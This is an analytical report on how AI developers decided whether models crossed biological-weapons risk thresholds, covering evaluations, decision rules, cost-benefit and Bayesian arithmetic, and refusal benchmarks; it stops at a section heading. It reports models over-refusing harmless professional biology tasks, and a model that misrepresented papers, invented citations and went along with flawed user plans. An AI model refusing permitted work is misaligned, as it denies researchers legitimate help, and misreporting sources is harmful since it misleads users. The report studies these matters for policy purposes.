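The tests for CB-2 still show some differences between models, but they cover only a small part of what the threshold describes. No Mythos model's average score on the RNA test beat the best human's, although individual runs of Mythos 5 and 5.1 did. People had at most three hours for the test, so matching them is well short of replacing a specialist for an entire project. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator.

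In Dyno's other test, models predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten the reference score, so passing doesn't distinguish Mythos from much weaker models. Anthropic paid more attention to how potentially misleading training data affected performance. Earlier models did worse when given this data, while Mythos 5's performance remained stable. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment and counted it among its strongest evidence for CB-2.

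### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic gave two main reasons in June for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment and tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes carrying it out even after noticing its flaws. In September, Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 occasionally misrepresented papers' findings, and that it produced laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

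These are good reasons under the new definition. One of the most useful things a specialist can do for a team is tell it when its plan won't work. If a model makes a bad plan longer and more detailed, the team still needs the specialist.

Anthropic weighed the evidence differently than it had in 2025, though. Opus 4's trial result was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's line, but the company wasn't reassured and applied the safeguards. Biologists using the Mythos models wrote significantly better protocols, and generalists using them matched specialists, but Anthropic gave more weight to experts' findings that the models showed poor judgment and produced unworkable plans. Anthropic still presumes that a frontier model meets CB-1 unless there is "compelling evidence to the contrary", but it made no such presumption about CB-2, even for a model it placed near the threshold. The policy it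 replaced in February would have required it to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Some of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls below the CB-2 threshold is also weaker than it looks. Red-teamers mostly used helpful-only versions, and Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the finished model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but said this possible difference modestly reduced its confidence. A test meant to show that a model is below a threshold should use the strongest available version, and the one tested here may have been weaker in the areas that determined the conclusion.

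Anthropic also notes that it couldn't test in practice whether Mythos 5's designs would work. It discusses this alongside the model's weaknesses, but the lack of testing isn't evidence that the designs would fail.

Weaknesses can disappear quickly, too. Mythos 5 consistently invented citations in June, but by September Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Some of the model errors that held novices back in the wet-lab trial in 2025 were also gone within a year. Poor judgment may be harder to fix than false citations, but a developer that relies on this weakness when deciding on safeguards has to check for it again in every model.

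### Two outside reviews

In a review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, the group MCNAIR observed that most of Anthropic's case depends on failures that people found in red-teaming: poor strategic judgment, a lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical advice. This is a fair description, because the models do well on the automated tests for CB-2, so Anthropic can't use those tests to argue that the models are below that threshold. MCNAIR names the RNA task as the newest of these tests and dates it to May 2026, but Anthropic had already used it in April. The test on virus shells seems to be newer, since it appears in the June system card but not in April's.

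Relying on human raters is reasonable, because nobody has a good automatic test of whether a research idea is new or a plan is wise. But the raters are few and disagree, and the benchmarks that could be repeated hundreds of times are no longer informative. A larger panel would help, especially if its members rated plans without knowing which model, if any, had helped write them.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but described Anthropic's method as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. The first complaint is mostly right. Anthropic published a numerical cutoff for red-teaming in April, but in September it reported ratings on the same scale without restating the cutoff. It has published no cutoff for the exercise with generalists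 and specialists, which in June it considered the strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2. If generalists matching specialists isn't enough, Anthropic could say in advance what would be, such as the same result on several tasks or plans that graders consider feasible.

### Wider safeguards without the label

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, in addition to the ASL-3 filters against known weapons. When a user triggers the new classifiers in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model, which is weaker, answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos.

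In practice, this is a middle level between CB-1 and CB-2. It resembles Google DeepMind's alert, except that Anthropic hasn't named it or said what would place a model at that level.

Anthropic said at launch that it had made Fable 5's biology safeguards broad rather than precise so that it could release the model sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the original blocks must therefore have affected requests that Anthropic was later willing to allow. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 has "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, which presumably means the looser version.

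A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have added little to Anthropic's existing safeguards. For models above the threshold, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, which it was already doing. It would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. The larger difference is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry above CB-2, which include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic couldn't yet provide that security, so a positive finding would have meant admitting that its own model needed it.

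Anthropic acknowledged that weakness in June, writing that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such attackers were making this a priority. Classifiers don't prevent theft, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced groups, some of which might be able to attempt it. Anthropic judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

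Anthropic's assessment of known weapons had also become less reassuring. In February and April, it called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". By June this was "low but still not negligible", although the company described its analysis as very similar to February's. It kept the less reassuring assessment in September, citing its August Risk Report, in which it had also disclosed the 11-month gap in its biological classifiers for contractors. That gap was a failure to apply safeguards, not an error in classifying the model.

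In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that state-backed research groups were among those caught. Leong's headline goes further than Anthropic's quoted words, since research that could support a weapon isn't necessarily an attempt to build one.

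These users were trained scientists, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a model can turn a novice into a threat, which is the question behind CB-1. They are more relevant to CB-2, because they suggest that skilled, well-funded groups will use an ordinary account if it is useful enough. That supports Anthropic's decision to widen the filters on Fable. However, the cases don't show how much Claude helped these groups, and a company can only report the misuse it detects.

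## The decision rules compared

In the six decisions compared here, developers had similar kinds of evidence but didn't all respond the same way.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (novel weapons), June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Benchmarks, red-teaming, written-plan trial | Benchmarks, outside testers, survey of seven experts | Benchmarks on a version retrained for misuse, outside testers | Benchmarks, experts' estimates, outside testers | New benchmark scores; trial and red-teaming of Opus 4 | Benchmarks, red-teaming, written exercises |
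| Human trial? | Yes, small | Only with safeguards on | No | No | Only of older models | Yes, but only the chemical one had a control group |
| What decided it | Gains over Sonnet 3.7, after an advance decision to be cautious | Small gains over models near the threshold | No better overall than o3 | Experts' estimates and general ability | At least as capable as Opus 4 | Experts found poor judgment and few new ideas |
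| Default when evidence conflicts | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | None stated; judged below High | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Judged not crossed, but filters widened |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | The company, with review by its safety council | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
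| Reversible? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would lift the safeguards | A finding that the model is below the threshold | Nothing named at launch | Not applicable | "Further analysis", which cleared the model in November | "Compelling evidence", not defined | Nothing named, though Anthropic loosened the filters by August |

None of these decisions depended mainly on a trial comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. OpenAI made the only irreversible decision, to release gpt-oss, without such a trial.

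A developer can still act on later evidence if its model is closed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, provided for withdrawing a model the company couldn't protect and replacing it with a weaker one. The policy also warned that its required safeguard tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model with public weights.

### Four rules for adding safeguards

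Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 was "activate unless ruled out". To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and serious forms of misuse, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from it, and forecast how the model's results might improve before the next round of tests. Once models beat experts on the benchmarks, it is very hard to produce strong evidence that they lack the skills, so under this rule almost every new frontier model gets the stricter safeguards.

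OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent amounts to activating safeguards when small gains add up. This rule guards against gradual drift but requires some idea of how close earlier models were to the threshold, which OpenAI never published. Google DeepMind's rule was to activate safeguards at an alert level set below the real threshold.

By 2026 Anthropic had moved to the rule "match the last model that was given safeguards", and OpenAI was in effect doing the same with its main closed models. Of the four rules, this one takes the least effort to apply. OpenAI's framework also applies the reasoning in reverse, so if a model was below High, versions that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. In both cases, any mistake about the original model carries over to its successors.

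The decisions on gpt-oss and on Mythos 5's ability to help with novel weapons don't fit any of these rules. In both cases, the company had doubts but placed the model below the threshold.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

All four rules can require safeguards before a developer thinks its model has probably crossed the threshold. A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that the safeguards would avert if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The developer should activate them when

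*p* × *H* > *C*.

Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*, the break-even point. If safeguards cost a twentieth of the harm they would avert, they are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%. A developer can therefore think its model is probably harmless and still be right to add them.

The formula also shows what each rule assumes. "Activate unless ruled out" makes sense if the break-even point is low. The rule about small gains accounts for the possibility that *p* passes the break-even point gradually. Matching the last model works because a more capable model should have at least as high a *p*, as long as *H* and *C* haven't changed.

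For an open model, the only reliable safeguard is not to publish the weights, so *C* includes everything people would have gained from the release. That could justify releasing gpt-oss at a value of *p* high enough to require safeguards on ChatGPT agent, but it couldn't justify calling gpt-oss less capable.

### What a null result does to *p*

Suppose that a developer starts with *p* at 30% and runs an uplift trial. If the model gives no real uplift, the trial has a 90% chance of a null result. If there is real uplift, the trial misses it half the time. (All these numbers are illustrative.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of real uplift after a null result is

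(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%.

A better trial, which misses real uplift only one time in ten, would lower *p* to about 4.5%. With a break-even point of 5%, only the better trial would justify lifting the safeguards. The answer also depends on where the developer started:

| Starting *p* | After a null from the weaker trial | After a null from the better trial |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
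| 30% | 19% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 45% | 14% |

This is a good reason for a developer not to change a designation because of a weak null result. If *p* starts at 30%, a null result can bring it below 5% only if the trial would miss real uplift no more than about 11% of the time. If "real uplift" means a doubling of the success rate, the Active Site trial would have missed it about 64% of the time, so a null result would have lowered *p* only to about 23%.

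As far as outsiders can tell, no null result has changed a designation. Google DeepMind came closest when it cleared Deep Think, but it didn't name a trial as the reason.

In this example, the weaker trial can't affect the decision, because a null result leaves *p* above 5% and a positive result raises it. But for a model whose *p* starts at 8%, the same trial could determine whether to add safeguards. This supports Anthropic's practice of reserving its uplift trials for models below the frontier, where *p* is more likely to be near the break-even point.

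A null result also lowers *p* only for the models used in the trial, and Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.6 by the time Active Site published.

### Turning a trial result into expected deaths

To use the formula, a developer also needs a value for *H*. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, shows how to estimate one. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000. His model multiplies six quantities:

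expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*.

*A* is the number of people with enough education and money to try. *L* is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the chance that such a person would also get past practical obstacles and the police. *R* is the share who would attempt it in a given year, *E* is the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it did. Righetti estimates *A*, *L*, *O* and *R* separately for biologists with PhDs, people with science degrees and everyone else.

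Laboratory trials provide evidence about *L*, and trials of written plans provide some evidence about *O*. Righetti gets the other quantities from population data, past attacks, natural pandemics, interviews and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. He considers the public evidence on *R* weak and suggests that national security agencies may have better data.

He then asks what would happen if AI models passed two tests. In a randomised trial, they would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. They would also have to help people write attack plans that average 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 experiment.

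| Median estimate, without further safeguards | Current risk | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such a project | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median of 8,000 expected deaths if AI passes both tests. Everyone was very uncertain, and Righetti's own 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

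The increase comes partly from the trial result and partly from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people without a PhD who attempt an attack. No uplift trial could test that assumption. He also estimates that of would-be attackers who put in a month of work, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. This affects how to interpret a trial, because a model that helps only very persistent people would add less to the risk than one that helps those who would otherwise soon give up.

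If the safeguards averted all of this additional harm, *H* would be about $100 billion a year, and a break-even point of 5% would mean they cost $5 billion a year. But one company's safeguards can't avert all of it, because some attackers would use another model. If they averted a tenth, the same break-even point would mean they cost $500 million a year.

There is also a reason to use a higher *H*. Righetti's main figures are medians, but *p* × *H* requires an average, and a few very bad possibilities pull the average above the median. If his estimates roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities this uncertain, the average would be about four times the median.

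Righetti presents his estimates as one input to a company's decisions about safeguards, and he doesn't say which safeguards it should choose. Anthropic cited his work in February 2026 as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but it didn't publish a similar calculation for its own models.

### How strong a null is depends on the threshold

The Active Site result looks much more reassuring under Righetti's ten-point test. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. A ten-point rise is therefore unlikely, at least for the models and tasks in that trial. The trial isn't directly comparable to Righetti's test, which concerns a complete procedure over three months. Still, the same trial can be weak evidence against a doubling and fairly strong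 evidence against a ten-point rise.

This exposes a weakness in the simple formula, which treats a model as either above or below the threshold. Modest uplift does less harm than large uplift, and trials are much better at ruling out large uplift. Suppose there is a 10% chance of large uplift, a 20% chance of modest uplift that would do a tenth as much harm, and a 70% chance of none. Let *H* now stand for the harm that safeguards would avert if the uplift is large. Before the trial, the safeguards are worth 12% of *H* on average. If the trial misses modest uplift 60% of the time and large uplift 5% of the time, a null result reduces their value to about 2% of *H*. Safeguards that cost 5% of *H* would then no longer be worthwhile, even though there would still be about a 17% chance of some uplift.

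A developer that wants to dismiss a null result because the trial could have missed a modest effect also has to argue that a modest effect would do serious harm, or that its newer models are likely to help more than the ones in the trial. The second argument is stronger for 2026 models.

### Where the reasoning is open to abuse

No developer in these cases has published its values for *p* or *H*. Without those values, almost any decision can look reasonable. A company could justify keeping its safeguards by setting the break-even point at 5%, or removing them by setting it at 25%. In the first worked example, raising it from 5% to 25% would be enough to make the weaker null result sufficient for removal.

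Anthropic already describes its decisions in cost-benefit terms. Its current policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In February, Anthropic wrote that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It also worried that filters covering everything relevant to novel weapons would hold back useful research, and wasn't sure that any way of making the risk from those weapons very low would pass such a test. These are judgments about *p*, *H* and *C*, but readers can't check them without numbers.

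Developers have reasons to hesitate. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and practical laboratory skill is hard to account for. These problems make it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines. A developer could still publish a range, as Righetti does, and show whether its decision would be the same at both ends.

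The rules also don't specify which trial result would be enough. OpenAI's framework lists wet-lab studies among the deeper checks that its advisory group may request, without requiring one or setting a passing result. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The 2025 version required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covered whether they were suitable and working properly. Anthropic replaced the policy before the first year was over.

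Without a standard set in advance, a developer can dismiss a null result as too weak or accept it as reassuring, depending on whether it wants to keep safeguards. It could also run several weak trials and combine their results. Starting from 30%, four independent null results from the weaker trial in the example would bring *p* below 5%. But trials that share a flaw, such as participants who don't know how to question the model, aren't independent, so repeating them would add much less evidence than this calculation implies.

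A company's incentives can also distort *C* and *H*. The company pays for the filters and loses the customers they annoy, while an epidemic would mostly harm other people. If it counts only its own losses, it will set the break-even point too high. Competition also raises this point. If half the attackers would switch to an unprotected rival, *H* falls by half and the break-even point doubles. OpenAI's clause on competitors allows this kind of reasoning only within limits.

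A developer could prevent much of this by publishing a few figures before a trial: the smallest effect that would matter, the chance the trial would miss it, and the result that would lead the company to remove its safeguards. Righetti's ten-point test shows that such a standard can be specific without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

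## How outsiders judged the weighting

Because the developers didn't publish values for *p*, *H* or *C*, outsiders had to judge their decisions from whatever test results they released. Early verdicts were mostly favourable. In June 2025, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, because the tests made the risk plausible even though they gave no strong evidence of it.

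If a company adds safeguards unless it can rule out the risk, a plausible risk is enough reason to add them. But Ho and Berg didn't estimate what the safeguards would cost, so their verdict doesn't establish whether the benefits would justify that cost.

OpenAI got warmer praise from Teran in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit. Teran commended the company for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence of risk, but left open whether the filters would withstand attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone misusing the system.

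Later tests showed that an outsider's judgment of such safeguards can go out of date within months. SecureBio's *BioTIER* includes 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users, though it would allow answers to about a third of them for vetted scientists. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of these prompts in May 2026 and 52.3% in early July, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. OpenAI may disagree with SecureBio about which prompts a model should refuse, so the drop doesn't prove that its safeguards failed.

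### Skill and equipment as the real barriers

Some scholars of weapons programmes think AI developers worry about the wrong obstacle. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in a Georgetown University journal, argues that threat assessments overrate knowledge that can be written down and underrate both tacit knowledge and the difficulty of combining many stages of work into a functioning programme. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar case, noting that protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. If these critics are right, a high score on a written test should hardly change a developer's estimate of *p*.

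In the press article *Bio hazards*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University also argues that a beginner who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

Bad advice did mislead many participants in the Active Site trial, but 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and her argument loses force as errors become rarer. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions and the user follows the model's advice on all of them without noticing any errors. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the chance of getting through without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 82%. (These figures are illustrative, and they ignore both retries and physical skill.)

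Ho and Berg accept that the tests miss physical skill, but think critics overstate its importance. They write that expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other bottlenecks. Some tacit knowledge is judgment, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a model can help with that in words. The podcast host Robert Wiblin went further when introducing an interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange, writing that the reassurance from tacit knowledge "is crumbling" because models had beaten virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

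The Active Site trial doesn't fully support either side. Participants whose models beat experts on that test were no more likely than the control group to finish the main tasks, but many in that group learned cell culture on their own.

The other common objection is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to one. No later trial has tested this objection, and Active Site's trial couldn't, because it gave all participants a laboratory to work in.

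The Georgetown article recommends that policy disrupt how people acquire expertise and integrate the stages of a programme, rather than regulate new technology by default. The developers' filters partly do this, because they are meant to stop a user from getting help with one problem after another over weeks or months, which is one way a beginner might acquire expertise. Someone could therefore accept the scholars' account, lower their estimate of *p*, and still think the filters worthwhile if they had few drawbacks.

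### What the filters cost biologists

Working biologists say the filters seriously hinder their work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who said of using frontier AI in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite a widely used genetics program in another programming language. The filter flagged the request immediately and offered to pass it to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the model answered normally soon afterwards.

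In 2026, several groups measured how often refusals happen, which anecdotes like these can't show. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same while the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a hazardous organism, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. The table compares the results for the harmless targets with those from SecureBio's first round of tests.

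| Model | *RefusalBench*: harmless targets refused | *BioTIER*: harmless prompts refused | *BioTIER*: dangerous and dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 11% to 14% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 2% or less | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 2% to 5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2% or less | 45.5% |
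| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 2% or less | Below 30% |

The harmless requests in *RefusalBench* are professional design tasks, while SecureBio's are generally shorter and more conceptual. The most cautious Claude models refused SecureBio's harmless prompts mainly when the topic was close to a dangerous one. Together, the results suggest that refusals of harmless requests affect professional biologists much more than students or curious members of the public.

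In tests, Kimi K2.6 refused nine in ten harmless design tasks but answered most of SecureBio's dangerous prompts. A model is unlikely to do both, so how one of the groups ran its tests may have affected the result.

The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the clearest evidence for the biologists' complaint. Refusals of requests about harmless targets more than doubled, while both versions refused every request about the most hazardous ones. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes the two groups by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for the most hazardous ones, and this difference fell from 0.67 to 0.23. They conclude that the tightening did not improve detection, but their test could not have shown an improvement because Opus 4.6 already refused every highest-risk request. A stricter filter might also do better against disguised requests,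 which these prompts weren't designed to test.

Grok 4.20 shows that a model can refuse openly harmful requests without many false alarms. Like the Claude models, it refused all 15 of the explicitly harmful prompts that Weidener and colleagues used as a check, but it refused only 3% of the harmless ones. On SecureBio's larger and more varied set, however, Grok missed about a fifth of the prompts in the first round and about a third in July, while the strictest Claude models missed about one in 20. Anthropic's extra caution therefore seems to catch more dangerous requests, though it greatly hinders protein designers.

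*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks that involve working with data files. Of these, 61 were routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 were newly written tasks that concealed a hazard in the data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

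Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model examined the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to wording.

The benchmark exaggerates this problem by design, because its routine tasks use many alarming words and its hazardous tasks avoid them. Dangerous requests may be easier to spot in ordinary use, though a careful attacker would also avoid alarming words. The researchers also acknowledge that their routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so some refusals may be deliberate policy rather than mistakes.

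Users can also take a refused question to another model. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes getting help from a DeepSeek model after another model had declined, and asks what the safeguard achieved. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, and DeepSeek answered it for five cents. A molecular biologist gave DeepSeek's answer 85%, and gave 75% to one from the older Claude Opus 5. This was one expert's grading of one question, but *BioTIER* shows that switching is easy for dangerous questions too. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse.

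In the cost-benefit formula, refusals raise *C*, and the ease of switching lowers *H*. How much *H* falls is unclear, because SecureBio counted an answer if it contained what the user asked for, even if it was wrong, and open models still trail the best closed ones. Someone who switches may therefore get worse help, although this protection shrinks as open models improve.

Anthropic largely conceded the complaint about Fable 5. Even when it announced the August cut in blocks, the company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It offers professionals a verification programme that gives them more permissive versions of its models.

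Anthropic also justified the filters by saying its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", a firmer claim than it had made about Opus 4. If that's right, strict filters are easier to defend on Fable than they were on Opus 4. But it doesn't explain why the four Claude models in *RefusalBench*, all less capable than Fable, refused 84% of enzyme-design requests involving harmless human proteins.

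Verification will help researchers whose employers can vouch for them more than it helps others. In the OpenAI forum post *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one user complained that broad restrictions add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to laboratory supplies and computing is already unequal.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

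Other critics argued in 2026 that trials with novices test the wrong people. They reasoned that experts should benefit from a new ability before beginners do, because experts know what to ask a model and can tell when its answer is wrong. By the time a trial detects help for novices, a model may have been helping trained people for a long time. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

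The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. For the two groups to add equally to the danger, a model would have to raise a biologist's chance of success by 1,500 times as much as a novice's. A gap that large is conceivable, because a model may add almost nothing to the chances of someone who would give up in the first week. The calculation also assumes that bad intentions are equally common in both groups.

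Many biosecurity specialists worry most about people between these groups, who have some laboratory experience but lack a particular skill or piece of knowledge. These people outnumber experts, and a model could supply what they lack. OpenAI's seven testers expected ChatGPT agent to help such people most.

There is some evidence both for and against the idea that experts benefit from models before novices do. METR reports that 40% of the Active Site participants who had models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped them troubleshoot. This fits the idea that novices use models badly. But Zhang and colleagues found that models helped novices a great deal with written questions, so experts don't necessarily benefit first from every ability.

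The worrying uses of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September give more reason to study experts. Gounder (2026) counts five in *Anthropic report*, all involving scientists.

The expert argument is mostly a criticism of the thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are about people with basic training, so a trial with novices is the right way to test whether a model has crossed them. The argument matters more when a company considers removing safeguards. Filters meant to stop novices also stop many requests from experts, so a null result among novices wouldn't show that the filters were unnecessary.

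Trials with experts are harder to run. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that it is difficult to recruit experts, define success in original research, and oversee such work responsibly. Experts also differ so much in experience that small groups may be badly matched, which is a problem for Anthropic's trials with groups of 6 to 12 biologists.

One solution is a *crossover trial*, in which each expert does one task with a model and a similar task without it. If people's two scores have a correlation of *r*, a crossover trial needs about (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups for the same precision. With *r* at 0.7, 15 experts would give about the same precision as 100 in separate groups. The organisers would need two equally difficult tasks, and would have to vary the order in case people learn from the first one.

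### Who checks the developers

Ho and Berg complained that outsiders mostly had to trust the companies' accounts of their own tests. Anthropic had described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't stated what score on any test would cause concern. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about whether they had tested for biological risk. Publishing more also exposed Anthropic to more criticism. Its 5× threshold seemed to require a score of 125%, which outsiders could point out only because Anthropic had published the threshold.

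A company that tests itself has a reason to test too little or to play down what it finds, because a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. In May and July 2025, both companies acted against this incentive by adding safeguards that their results didn't clearly show were needed. The concern is more serious for higher thresholds, where a finding could stop a release. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic supports this concern.

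OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about missing thresholds by publishing its thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. But reviewers of Anthropic's later decisions on novel weapons still couldn't tell what result would have changed those decisions.

Another complaint is that companies revise their commitments as they come due. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced that promise, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs, which the new policy lacked.

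The revision was public, and Anthropic's board has to approve such changes, but a promise does little to bind a company that can replace it before having to keep it. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model needed it, so it could argue that it hadn't yet "reached" that level and that the promise didn't apply. A developer can therefore get credit for caution without taking on the duties that would follow from finding that a model needs the safeguards. Lovely's complaint looks stronger in hindsight, because Anthropic replaced much of the policy nine months later.

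Ho and Berg would put more trust in outside evaluators such as SecureBio, RAND, and the British and American government institutes. But as of June 2025, the government institutes had published results for only a few models, some of which they didn't name. A company's own tests were often the only ones available when it chose its safeguards.

By 2026 outside testing had increased, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* objects that companies often decide what the testers may examine and have no duty to act on the results. It cites the dispute over Fable 5 in June as a warning. The US Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the model's safeguards, and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the government relented. SecureBio thinks a similar scramble over biology would be more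 dangerous because biological ability is harder to measure than hacking.

SecureBio wants to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or uses, and wants the government to offer some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models. SecureBio would benefit from these policies, since it sells no frontier model and earns part of its income from evaluation, but its complaint about testers' limited powers could still be valid.

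Standard tests would make it harder for a company to choose flattering comparisons, but they wouldn't show what people can do in a laboratory. SecureBio also leaves open who should have the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Trials on a schedule

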